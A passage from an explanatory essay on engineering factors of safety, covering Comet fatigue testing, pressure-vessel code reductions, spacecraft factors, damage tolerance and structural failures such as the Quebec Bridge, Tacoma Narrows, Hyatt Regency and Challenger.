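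Two Comets crashed in 1954, one off Elba in January and one near Naples in April. Investigators at Farnborough put another Comet from service, G-ALYU, in a tank of water. They used water because it barely compresses, so a burst cabin would not explode. Pumps raised the cabin pressure to its level at 40,000 feet while jacks flexed the wings. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that this reproduced the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes. The cabin failed after 3,060 cycles, 1,230 in real flights and 1,830 in the tank. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that fatigue of the pressure cabin had caused the Elba crash. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer for Naples because nobody could recover the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

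The test fuselage had lasted almost six times as long as G-ALYU because engineers had used it for strength tests first. They had loaded it to twice the working pressure, and this strengthened the corners of the windows against fatigue. Suppose the metal at a corner yields at 350 MPa, and the working pressure would stress it to 300:

1. Doubling the pressure should raise the stress to 600 MPa, but the metal stretches permanently at 350 and the stress stops there.
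2. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by the full 600 MPa, to −250. The surrounding metal is now squeezing the corner.
3. Each later flight takes the corner from −250 to +50 MPa instead of from 0 to 300.

The Comet's test fuselage had been loaded to twice its working pressure before the fatigue test, which left the metal at the window corners in compression. Fatigue cracks grow mainly while metal is in tension, so the corners lasted much longer than they would have otherwise. Airliners in service lacked this protection because they had never been loaded to that pressure. A letter in IMechE's *Testing the Comet* defends the designers on the ground that they did more fatigue testing than the regulations required. That may be fair to them, but extra cycles on the same fuselage could not have revealed that airliners in service would crack much sooner.

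The cabin also shows that a factor on static strength is a poor guide to how a structure will withstand repeated loading. The test fuselage had a factor of at least 2 against bursting under a single load, yet the Elba Comet broke up at ordinary cabin pressure. A strength test measures what a new structure can carry once. Fatigue life depends on how many times the load is repeated and on the highest stress at some small detail, such as a window corner, which may hardly affect the strength of the whole. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) write that airliner designers in the 1930s concentrated on static strength and gave little or no thought to fatigue.

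In the tank test, G-ALYU reached the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours, but one of the lost Comets had flown only about 2,700, or roughly 900 three-hour flights. According to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a lawyer asked Percy Walker, head of the structures department at Farnborough, whether he would have predicted a fatigue failure at 2,700 hours from the tank test alone. Fatigue lives vary far more than strengths do, so one specimen is a poor guide to the shortest life in a fleet.

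*Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956) said that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical than people had generally supposed. British rules changed that July to call for a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work" (Aerossurance). NASA's more general rule for spacecraft is that test hardware should represent the flight configuration as far as practical and that engineers must document any differences.

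Manufacturers now allow for variation in fatigue life by testing an airframe for several lifetimes of flights. The first 777 fatigue airframe went through 120,000 simulated flights, which Boeing (1997) equated to 60 years of service. The 777-9 is due to complete the same number, which is more than three lifetimes. It had passed 63,000 by July 2026, and the rig averages about 160 flights a day, so the rest would take about another year. Most of the flights simulate short hops in calm weather, and a few simulate long ones through thunderstorms over mountains. Engineers also use the results to plan inspections. But the test compresses decades of flying into a couple of years, which leaves little time for corrosion, so it can't reproduce everything that ages an airplane.

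Fatigue tests find problems that strength tests miss. EASA's *Wings* (2012), a safety directive for the A380, describes cracks that appeared in the wing's front spar during the full-scale fatigue test. NASA (2025) sets requirements for both the strength and the life of its liquid-fueled rocket engines. The life requirements cover fatigue and creep (slow stretching under a steady load).

### The factor of 2.0 for untested parts

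Spacecraft have too many parts for engineers to test every one. Some projects have instead made untested parts stronger, usually with a factor of 2.0 in place of the usual 1.4. Zipay and colleagues tried to find out where this "no-test" factor came from and found several precedents, with different numbers:

| Untested hardware | Factor on yielding | Factor on breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Skylab launch shroud | 2.0 | 3.0 |
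| NASA Goddard's general recommendation | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Hubble Space Telescope, metal parts | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Long Duration Exposure Facility experiments | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Space Station structures designed mainly for loads in orbit | 1.25 | 2.0 |

Another precedent came early in the Space Shuttle program, when the Air Force had to modify payloads to fit the Shuttle after it had already tested them to ultimate load. Engineers agreed to accept the modifications on analysis alone if the modifications had a factor of 2.0. This was fairly safe because tests had already confirmed how the rest of the payload carried its loads. Many designers of Shuttle and Space Station payloads later came to treat 2.0 as a rule for any untested structure, although the Shuttle's own requirements for verifying payloads gave no such factor.

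Raising the factor of safety from 1.4 to 2.0 covers a calculation that overstates a part's strength by up to 43%, and for a small bracket the added weight may cost less than a test. The A380 and 777X calculations were wrong by only a few percent, but those manufacturers' methods drew on years of earlier tests. Some errors are much larger than 43%. If the designer of the 2-meter cylinder forgot the knockdown factor and applied a factor of 2.0 to the theoretical buckling stress, the real factor could be as low as 2.0 × 0.357 = 0.71, and the cylinder could collapse below its limit load.

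Zipay and colleagues don't accept a factor of 2.0 as a reason to skip testing. They argue that a higher factor still doesn't cover mistakes in design, analysis and manufacturing, which they also exclude from the ordinary factor, and that it can't save a part whose material breaks without warning. They cite the rules for Constellation, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, under which no "analysis-only" factor removed the need for structural testing. Engineers could still certify a structure by analysis, but they had to justify the decision and choose the factor case by case.

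NASA's general standard also has a no-test factor, 5.0, for glass that engineers have analysed but not tested. That factor is much higher than 2.0 and applies to only one material and one kind of use.

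## Reducing the margin as knowledge improves

If engineers add strength when they know less, they should be able to remove some as they learn more. The factor for pressure vessels, such as boilers and gas tanks, has fallen partly for this reason. But engineers have also cut factors to save steel or weight, and the aircraft factor has stayed at 1.5 since the 1930s.

### Pressure vessels

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first published its boiler code in 1914. The code sets the allowable stress partly by dividing the metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks, by a factor. The table applies successive factors to the rod's steel, which breaks at 400 MPa. The last column shows the wall thickness needed for a cylindrical vessel with a radius of 1 meter to hold a pressure of 2 MPa, about 20 times atmospheric. For a thin wall, the thickness is the pressure times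 the radius, divided by the allowable stress.

| Rules | Factor on tensile strength | Allowable stress (MPa) | Wall thickness (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| During the war | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Late 1940s | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| Ordinary rules, about 1950 to 1999 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary rules since July 1999 | 3.5 | 114 | 17.5 |
| Division 2 in the 1990s | 3 | 133 | 15 |
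| Division 2, lowest factor since 2007 | 2.4 | 167 | 12 |

The early changes are poorly documented. In the engineering forum thread *1949 Code Allowables*, jharris3 reported that the code allowed a stress of 13,750 psi in one grade of steel in 1943 and 1952, but only 11,000 psi in 1949. These figures fit a tensile strength of 55,000 psi divided by safety factors of 4 and 5. Someone replied that the factor dropped to 4 during the war to save steel, rose again afterwards, and returned to 4 in the 1950 edition. In *1946 ASME Sect 8*, MIMFFS dates the two reductions to 1944 and 1951, although the 1943 stress suggests that 1944 is too late. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, but the Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) also dates the lasting reduction to 4 to the 1950s. If the forum posts are right, the factor was first reduced because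 of a steel shortage rather than better knowledge.

ASME published Division 2, a set of alternative rules, in 1968 because knowledge had improved. Under the ordinary rules, designers calculated only the basic stress around the vessel's circumference. They knew that stresses were higher at some corners and joints, but allowed for them through the factor of safety and rules of shape. ASME (1969) explained that detailed stress analysis could replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". Finite element analysis, one way to calculate stresses in detail, had become a useful design tool in the early 1960s, according to Jones (1989).

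In exchange for the lower factor, Division 2 asked for more than a single stress calculation. Designers had to consider what each stress would do if the metal yielded. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a pressure stress and a thermal stress that both come to 200 MPa. Engineers usually judge the thermal stress to be much less severe. If the metal stretches slightly, a thermal stress relaxes, but the pressure keeps pushing. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022), in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, set out the current limits. For a steel that yields at 250 MPa, they work out like this:

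- The average stress that pressure causes through the wall can be up to two-thirds of the yield strength, or 167 MPa.
- When the designer adds bending stress from the same load, the total can reach 250 MPa. A flat plate can carry 50% more bending after its surface begins to yield.
- When the designer also adds thermal stress, the total can vary by up to 500 MPa over a cycle. This figure assumes that the metal never yields. In reality it yields a little at first, then stays elastic in later cycles.

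Designers also had to check for fatigue where service conditions required it and choose materials that would resist brittle fracture. According to the MIT notes, the permitted stress also depends on quality assurance, including material tests, fabrication controls and in-service inspections.

ASME rewrote Division 2 in 2007. *Modernization of Pressure Vessel Design Codes ASME* cites progress in materials science, non-destructive testing, computer-aided design and the understanding of failure. The 2021 edition uses a factor of 3 for Class 1 vessels and 2.4 for Class 2. The Class 2 factor is less than half the factor used before the war. According to Lower and colleagues, it provides a margin against bursting and also allows for hard-to-quantify uncertainties in materials, loads, welding, shape and design method.

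The factor of safety in the ordinary rules fell from 4 to 3.5 without requiring designers to do a new kind of analysis for each vessel. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes the reduction to half a century of advances in steelmaking, welding, inspection and knowledge of fracture. The Welding Research Council reviewed burst tests, records of failures and foreign codes before recommending the change.

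The factor of 1.5 on yielding stayed the same, which limits the gain from lowering the factor on tensile strength. For the rod's steel, 250 ÷ 1.5 and 400 ÷ 2.4 both give 167 MPa. The Welding Research Council's work led to proposals for factors as low as 1.8 on tensile strength, but those would not make this vessel any thinner. They would help only with steels that yield at more than 62.5% of their tensile strength.

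The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board doesn't let engineers who recalculate an existing vessel use a higher stress than the code allowed when the vessel was built. Otherwise, owners could have a vessel built with a factor of 4 recalculated with the new factor of 3.5, which would allow 14% more pressure or some corrosion. The rule makes sense, because changing the code doesn't improve old steel or old welds.

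### Steel in buildings and bridges

Britain also reduced a factor because of the war. Teichgräber reports that the factor for the steel bars in reinforced concrete was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, because steel was short, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for members that bend and 1.8 for members that are simply pulled. After the war, engineers judged, partly from experience, that these factors were reasonable, and settled on 1.7 for both cases. The allowable stress therefore rose from 50% of the steel's strength to about 59%.

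Allowable stresses in structural metal have also risen over a longer period. The Board of Trade's Victorian limit for wrought-iron railway bridges was 77 MPa, about a quarter of the breaking stress. Today's American building rules allow 150 MPa in tension for a steel that yields at 250 MPa and breaks at 400. The factor of safety against breaking has therefore dropped from about 4 to about 2.7, and stronger metal accounts for the rest of the increase in allowable stress. The comparison is rough, since a railway bridge has to withstand moving trains and a building usually doesn't.

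### The spacecraft factor of 1.4

Zipay and colleagues trace the spacecraft factor to the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a piloted spaceplane that the US Air Force cancelled before it flew. Engineers at the Wright Air Development Center studied whether its large booster needed the aircraft factor of 1.5. They chose 1.4 on breaking to save weight, and combined it with 1.1 on yielding because they were uncertain about designing large pressure vessels that also had to withstand flight loads and heat.

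They meant the two factors to be used together, and only for that booster. NASA's programs adopted the 1.4 but often used a factor of 1.0 on yielding, which requires only that the metal not yield at limit load. The next table shows the highest stress each pair of factors allows at limit load in three metals from the 1940 manual.

| Metal | Aircraft: 1.5 on breaking, 1.0 on yielding (psi) | X-20 booster: 1.4 and 1.1 (psi) | Common NASA practice: 1.4 and 1.0 (psi) |
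|---|---|---|---|
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 40,000 | 36,400 | 40,000 |
| 24SRT aluminium sheet | 43,300 | 45,500 | 46,400 |
| X-4130 steel, thin plate and tube | 63,300 | 67,900 | 67,900 |

The X-20 rule required more metal than the aircraft rule for some alloys and less for others. A part made of 24ST would have needed 10% more, because that alloy yields long before it breaks. The rule saved metal only in alloys that break at less than about 1.36 times their yield stress. Dropping the 1.1 factor removed the extra protection against permanent stretching but kept the saving in those alloys.

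NASA compensated by making it less likely that a load would exceed the limit. Engineers updated the Shuttle's software on launch day to limit loads during ascent, and flight rules limited the aerodynamic loads during re-entry. Instruments measured loads in flight so that engineers could correct their models.

Such controls depend on good information. On the third Shuttle flight, the wind changed direction between the last balloon measurement and the launch. The change slightly overloaded one spot on the wing, but inspectors found no damage.

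In the early 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from all its centers to agree on minimum factors, and published the result in 1996. The engineers for crewed and robotic spacecraft agreed on 1.4 for metal structures. They thought a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the extra risk, even with nobody on board.

### The price of a reduction

Zipay and colleagues estimate the weight saving with a simple formula:

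new structural weight = old structural weight × (new factor ÷ old factor)^0.604

Reducing the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of the structural weight, or 400 kg on a 10-tonne structure, and reducing it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. The weight saving is proportionally smaller than the cut in the factor, presumably because stiffness or the thinnest practical sheet determines the size of some parts. These estimates come from a formula based on aluminium airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, so they may not apply to a modern composite airplane.

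To estimate the added risk, Zipay and colleagues assume that loads follow a bell curve and that every vehicle breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the average load is zero and the limit load is three standard deviations (3σ) above it, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5σ, and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2σ. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore raises the chance of exceeding the ultimate load from about 1 in 290,000 to about 1 in 75,000, a roughly fourfold increase. With a factor of 1.25, the chance would be 26 times as high as with 1.5.

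The fourfold increase depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table compares three load distributions with the same chance, about 1 in 740, of exceeding the limit load.

| Distribution of loads | Chance of exceeding ultimate load, factor of 1.5 | The same chance, factor of 1.4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, average load of zero | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 75,000 | 4 times |
| Bell curve, average at half the limit load | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 million | 34 times |
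| Exponential curve, starting at zero | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 times |

In the second case the risk becomes 34 times as high but remains tiny. In the third it only doubles, but it was much higher to begin with. Anyone deciding whether to accept a lower factor therefore needs to know the actual risk as well as the increase. The actual risk depends on rare loads, for which data are scarce. Zipay and colleagues offer their calculation as an illustration and warn that many other things affect reliability.

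A lower factor has other drawbacks. The metal works at a higher stress on every flight, which shortens its fatigue life. A vehicle that exceeds its limit load is also more likely to need repairs before it can fly again. Zipay and colleagues suggest first trying other ways to save weight, such as tightening manufacturing tolerances, hand-picking material and checking the load estimates for unnecessary caution.

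### Why aircraft stayed at 1.5

Better analysis alone has not reduced the aircraft factor of safety. The Air Corps made 1.5 a general requirement in 1934, when engineers calculated stresses by hand. US rules for transport airplanes still require it, although engineers now have finite element models and far more flight data. Even the earlier drop from 2.0 to 1.5 mostly brought the rules into line with how pilots were already flying.

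The US Air Force sponsored studies on replacing the factor of safety with calculated reliability. Muller and Schmid reviewed these studies and concluded in 1978 that airframe design would still need some factor, because the existing one covered "many contingencies". They also noticed that engineers tended to challenge the factor but avoid any change that might undermine confidence in future designs.

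If the factor mainly covers loads above the limit, as Zipay and colleagues argue, better stress analysis is no reason to lower it. The incentives also favor keeping it, because lowering it would save a manufacturer only a few percent of structural weight, and regulators would have to defend the new number after the first accident.

An airplane's actual reserve of strength can shrink even when the required factor stays the same. If a rough calculation understates a wing's strength by 10%, a wing designed to a factor of 1.5 has an actual factor of 1.67. With an exact calculation, designers can remove the extra metal and still meet the rule. Airbus came close to this when it designed the A380's wing with no calculated margin at ultimate load.

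### Hidden safety

Structural design codes keep most of their models simple so that designers can use them easily, and these simplifications are often cautious, which creates a reserve of safety. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich, calls this reserve "hidden safety". A more accurate model removes some of the reserve but also reduces uncertainty, so the structure can end up either safer or less safe.

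In the 1960s ASME chose a theory of yielding based on the greatest shear stress for its pressure vessel code. It knew that a theory based on the energy of distortion was usually more accurate, but the shear theory was easier to use and slightly more cautious. For a thin cylinder with a stress of 100 MPa around its circumference and 50 MPa along its length, the shear theory gives an equivalent simple pull of 100 MPa, and the energy theory gives 87 MPa. Since 2007, designers who use the detailed analysis in Division 2 of the code have had to use the energy theory. That change lowered their calculated stress for this cylinder by 13%, although the vessel, the pressure and the safety factor on yielding stayed the same.

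Teichgräber measured the effect for wind loads on buildings. He replaced the Eurocode's simple wind model with one that assumed long-term wind records from the site and wind-tunnel tests of a scale model. He then calculated the average strength the code's factors would require across a range of structures, and how often the resulting structures would fail. The last column of the table shows the extra factor on wind load that would restore the original average risk.

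| Improved part of the wind model | Required strength (Eurocode = 1) | Failure probability (Eurocode = 1) | Extra factor on wind load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure at the site | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Effect of terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 |
| Effect of the building's shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Effect of size and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 |

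With all four improvements, structures that comply with the same code and the same factors would be 38% weaker on average and more than four times as likely to fail. Engineers could still benefit from better models if they added back some of the strength saved to keep the average risk at its original level. Even if they applied the extra factor of 1.20 to the entire load, the required strength would be only 0.62 × 1.20 = 0.74 of the original, or about a quarter less.

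The first row shows the benefit of local measurements. Records from 265 German weather stations put the wind pressure used for design at 82% of the Eurocode's value on average, but the ratio varied widely between places. Local data let designers remove strength where the code is too cautious and add it where the code underestimates the wind. This reduces the average strength by a fifth and barely changes the risk.

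The results for terrain are less certain. Teichgräber used published estimates of the Eurocode's errors and found no data to check those for terrain or for size and vibration. The terrain estimates matter most because the terrain row has the largest increase in risk.

The same issue arises with old structures. If a bridge fails a check against the current code, engineers commonly repeat the check with a more detailed model, and many bridges then pass. Teichgräber points out that this uses up hidden safety, so the bridges that pass may be less safe on average than the standard check would have ensured. Strengthening an old bridge costs far more than adding steel to a new design, and he thinks this can justify accepting a slightly lower reliability. Indiana's rule for pressure vessels is stricter about the stresses engineers can use.

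### Damage tolerance

Engineers can also replace part of a margin with regular inspection. The Victorian boiler insurers who accepted a factor of 4 relied on their inspectors this way. Aircraft engineers now use a more precise method called damage tolerance. They assume that a part already contains a crack, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections that should find the crack before the part breaks.

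Suppose inspectors can detect a crack once it is 5 mm long, and the part will break when the crack reaches 50 mm. If tests and calculations show that this growth takes 12,000 flights, an inspection every 4,000 flights gives three chances to find the crack. If each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding it, all three will miss it once in a thousand times.

A cracked part is weaker than a new one, so its factor of safety falls as the crack grows. Designers typically require the part to carry about the limit load until someone finds the crack, so they allow the factor to fall from 1.5 to roughly 1. They accept this because the part should spend only a limited time in that state and is unlikely to meet its worst load before then.

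This allows engineers to use a lower factor of safety if they inspect the part more often. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 can raise the working stress by 7%. In many metals, cracks grow at a rate roughly proportional to the cube of the stress, so they would grow about 23% faster. The 12,000 flights would fall to about 9,800, and the airline would have to inspect the part every 3,250 flights to keep its three chances of finding the crack. The crack would also become dangerous at a shorter length, which would reduce the interval further.

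Inspection helps only with damage that people can find in time. It doesn't protect an undamaged wing from a violent gust, and repeating an inspection doesn't help if a fitting hides the crack. Where inspectors can't reach, designers can keep the stress low enough that cracks hardly grow, or add a second part that can carry the load if the first breaks. Both options usually require extra metal.

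## Spotting a margin that is not there

Engineers can give up part of a margin only if they have one. The Quebec Bridge, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the Hyatt Regency walkways and the seals of the space shuttle Challenger had little or no margin, although they all seemed to have enough. There were signs of the shortfall before each one failed.

### The Quebec Bridge

In 1907 workers were building the longest bridge span in the world across the St. Lawrence River near Quebec. On 29 August the southern half collapsed in about 15 seconds. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, 75 workers died and 11 of those on the span survived.

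The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the lower chords near the main pier. These were huge steel struts along the bottom of the bridge, and its weight compressed them lengthwise. Each chord had four tall, thin ribs side by side, joined by a lattice of small diagonal bars. The lattice was too weak to make the ribs act as one piece.

The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had raised the allowable stresses to about 21,000 psi under ordinary loads and 24,000 psi (165 MPa) under extreme ones. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) describes the ordinary stresses as apparently unprecedented in bridge engineering. The builders of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, the only comparable span, could load their steel to no more than 25% of its breaking strength, while Cooper's upper limit was about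 40%.

The bridge was also heavier than its designers assumed. A bridge designer has to guess the weight, design members to carry it, work out the weight again from the drawings, and repeat until the two figures agree. At Quebec nobody checked the assumed weight against the drawings. In April 1904 the Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the bridge, expected the steel to weigh about 62.7 million pounds. The weight calculated from the finished drawings was 73.3 million pounds, 17% more. The bridge's own weight caused about two-thirds of the stress in its main members, so this error alone should have raised the stress by about 11%. The Commission calculated an increase of at least 10% in the main chords near the piers.

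Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* explains that Phoenix had used the weight for a span of 488 meters, although the final span was 549 meters. The Commission found no satisfactory explanation, but partly blamed the rush to produce drawings after the project got its funding in 1903. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when much of the steel had been made and some was in place. He estimated that the error added 7 to 10% to the stresses, and let the work continue. The Commission thought it was serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

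The table shows how the factor of safety for a chord designed to the 24,000 psi limit disappears as the assumptions are corrected. Cooper apparently assumed that the steel would stay elastic up to 32,000 psi. The Commission thought the elastic limit of the riveted plates might be little more than 27,000 psi. It estimated that the first chord to fail was carrying 14 million pounds on 781 square inches of steel, or about 18,000 psi.

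| Assumptions | Strength (psi) | Stress under extreme load (psi) | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper's figures | 32,000 | 24,000 | 1.33 |
| Lower elastic limit | 27,000 | 24,000 | 1.13 |
| Lower elastic limit and true weight | 27,000 | 26,400 | 1.02 |
| Chord's actual strength and true weight | 18,000 | 26,400 | 0.68 |

The last correction is the largest, and it reflects how little anyone knew about such big struts. The Commission collected the results of 176 tests on built-up columns, and the largest column had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches. Published formulas for lattice design also gave widely different results for this chord, from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches of metal in the lattice bars. Phoenix's designing engineer, P. L. Szlapka, used 1.15 square inches.

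Phoenix had access to the world's most powerful compression-testing machine, and its president had ordered prompt completion of any special tests the engineers wanted. The engineers tested bars in tension but not the chords. After the collapse, Phoenix tested a one-third-scale model of the chord. It broke without warning at about 26,800 psi, when the lattice rivets failed. A simpler model with a stronger lattice reached 37,000 psi.

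The real chords began to bend visibly that August. Cooper's inspector, Norman McLure, reported the first serious case on 6 August. Cooper suspected that a swinging beam had hit the chord, while Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, thought it had left the workshop bent. McLure found no evidence of a blow and was sure that the chord had been straight when workers installed it. On 27 August he measured another chord and found that its bend had grown from 19 to 57 mm, according to Engineers Ireland. He wrote in a letter that this had taken little more than a week.

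Phoenix's engineer on the site, A. H. Birks, argued that the bends must be old, because the stress was still far below the planned maximum. The Commission sympathized, since engineers give such reasoning great weight. But Birks was relying on the stress calculation that the measurements gave reason to doubt. A strut that bends further from one week to the next at three-quarters of its full load has no margin left.

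McLure traveled to New York to show Cooper the measurements. Shortly after noon on 29 August, Cooper telegraphed Phoenix to add no more load. Deans read the message at about three o'clock. Later that afternoon, at almost the minute the bridge fell, he and his colleagues decided to wait until morning. The Commission believed that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgment might have saved the workers.

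### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had allowed for wind only as a constant push. Suspension bridges had been getting slimmer for decades. Engineers had learned to calculate how much the weight and tension of the cables help steady a long span, and they used this to justify shallower decks.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Depth of stiffening truss or girder (feet) | Depth ÷ span |
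|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 1/40 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 1/168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 1/209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 1/350 |

An earlier plan for Tacoma had a truss 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading bridge engineers of the day, replaced it with solid girders 8 feet deep, which were cheaper and looked more elegant. The deck was also only 39 feet wide.

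The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. A wind of that speed exerts a pressure of about 4.5 pounds per square foot, and perhaps twice that on a flat-sided girder. The designers had allowed for a steady pressure of at least 30 pounds per square foot, so the bridge should have withstood more than three times the pressure of the wind that destroyed it, before counting any factor of safety.

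The bridge failed by flutter, as an aircraft wing can. The deck began to twist, and the wind drove the twisting further. The bridge needed a stiffer or differently shaped deck. Stronger cables would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

Wind had already wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854. But later bridges with deep trusses stood firm, and engineers stopped thinking of wind as a danger. Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle* observes that each suspension bridge without wind problems brought the profession closer to the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

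The deck rippled in light winds even before the bridge opened, and local people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. Engineers tried to reduce the movement with cables and hydraulic buffers, and F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington tested models in a wind tunnel. Days before the collapse, he was proposing to cut holes in the girders or fit them with curved panels. The engineers treated the movement as a nuisance that needed fixing, but the bridge stayed open. Their strength calculations had not predicted the movement, which was a good reason to doubt that they covered everything the wind could do.

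### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The designers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City understood the load and how the structure could fail, but somebody changed a detail. Two walkways hung one above the other in the atrium, and on 17 July 1981 both fell during a dance, killing 114 people.

In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof, through the beams of the upper walkway, and down to the lower one. Suppose each walkway puts 50 kN on a rod. The top of the rod carries 100 kN, but the nut under the upper beam carries only the upper walkway's 50 kN.

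The steel fabricator proposed using two shorter rods instead, which would be easier to make and install. One ran from the roof to the upper walkway, and the other hung from the upper walkway's beam and held the lower walkway. The rods carried the same loads as before, but the nut under the upper beam now had to hold up both walkways, a load of 100 kN. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper person's grip has to support them both.

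Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30%, which is a margin of −0.7 by NASA's formula, compared with −0.4 for the Boston molasses tank.

The new arrangement was visible on the fabricator's drawings, which the engineers approved. Anyone who had traced the load through the upper beam would have seen that it had doubled. In 1979, part of the atrium roof fell during construction and the engineers agreed to check the steelwork, but they missed the doubled load again. The factor of safety came from the original calculation, and a change to any part that carries load is a reason to redo that calculation.

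### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but on some earlier flights hot gas had eaten into the rubber.

*Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported in 1986 that tests in 1977 had already shown a gap opening in the joint under pressure. Two NASA engineers had urged a redesign, but NASA rejected their advice. By 1985 O-ring problems were appearing regularly. A launch at 53°F had produced severe erosion, and Challenger launched at about 36°F.

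Before the flight, officials had considered the erosion from that earlier cold launch, which had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until engineers cut it one full radius deep. Officials divided one by a third and called the result "a safety factor of three."

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared the O-ring erosion to a crack in a bridge in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a bridge is meant to carry its load without damage, and the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so Feynman took the erosion as a clue that something was wrong.

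The number three was a ratio of two real measurements, but it wasn't strength divided by the largest expected load. The one-third erosion came from a single flight, and engineers didn't understand why some joints eroded more than others, so they could not rule out that the next ring would erode three times as deeply.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had partly built it by fitting a curve to data from a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. If the real erosion could easily be twice the prediction, erosion predicted to reach one-third of the critical depth could reach two-thirds, and the supposed factor of 3 would fall to 1.5. Gas had also leaked past rings without eating through them, so a ring could fail without eroding to the critical depth.

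Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, which is a factor of 2 on running time. Engineers later applied the rule to separate components, including the turbine blades in a fuel pump. The earliest known crack in one set of blades had appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds.

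A factor of 2 on that crack would have given a limit of 688 seconds. The new limit had a factor of 1 at best, because the crack could have formed at any time since the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, which reduces the factor to 0.84. Supporters of the limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

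Officials also argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and no blade had broken. Feynman accepted that this might be right, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But damage tolerance depends on knowing how fast cracks grow, and NASA didn't have a good estimate for these blades.

In both cases, damage that should have counted against the design came to be accepted. Feynman noticed that officials often treated an earlier successful flight as evidence that the same risk was safe to take again. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot does not make the next one safer.

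### Do successful designs lead to failures?

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, the British engineer Paul Sibly made a more general argument about success, based on large metal bridges that had collapsed after engineers extended an existing kind of design to new situations. Before each collapse, designers had been making spans longer or decks slimmer, trusting their calculations more, or lowering the factor of safety. There were usually warning signs, but people seldom took them seriously.

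Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, then noticed that the failures were about 30 years apart:

| Failure | Type of bridge | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | Cast-iron girder strengthened with wrought iron | 1847 | – |
| Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 1940 | 33 |
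| West Gate, Australia, and others | Steel box girder | About 1970 | 30 |

The engineer and writer Henry Petroski made the idea famous. According to Discover, he thought it took about 30 years for a new generation of engineers to arrive and ignore the old lessons.

The regular timing is weak evidence. Five failures give only four intervals, and the intervals depend on which failures are on the list. The Ashtabula bridge in Ohio fell in 1876 and killed at least 92 people, more than the Tay collapse did. Part of the second Quebec Bridge fell during construction in 1916, and the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio fell in 1967. Adding these three makes the intervals 29, 3, 28, 9, 24, 27 and 3 years. Sibly could reasonably reply that he was looking for a particular kind of failure, but whoever decides which collapses are of that kind has usually seen their dates already.

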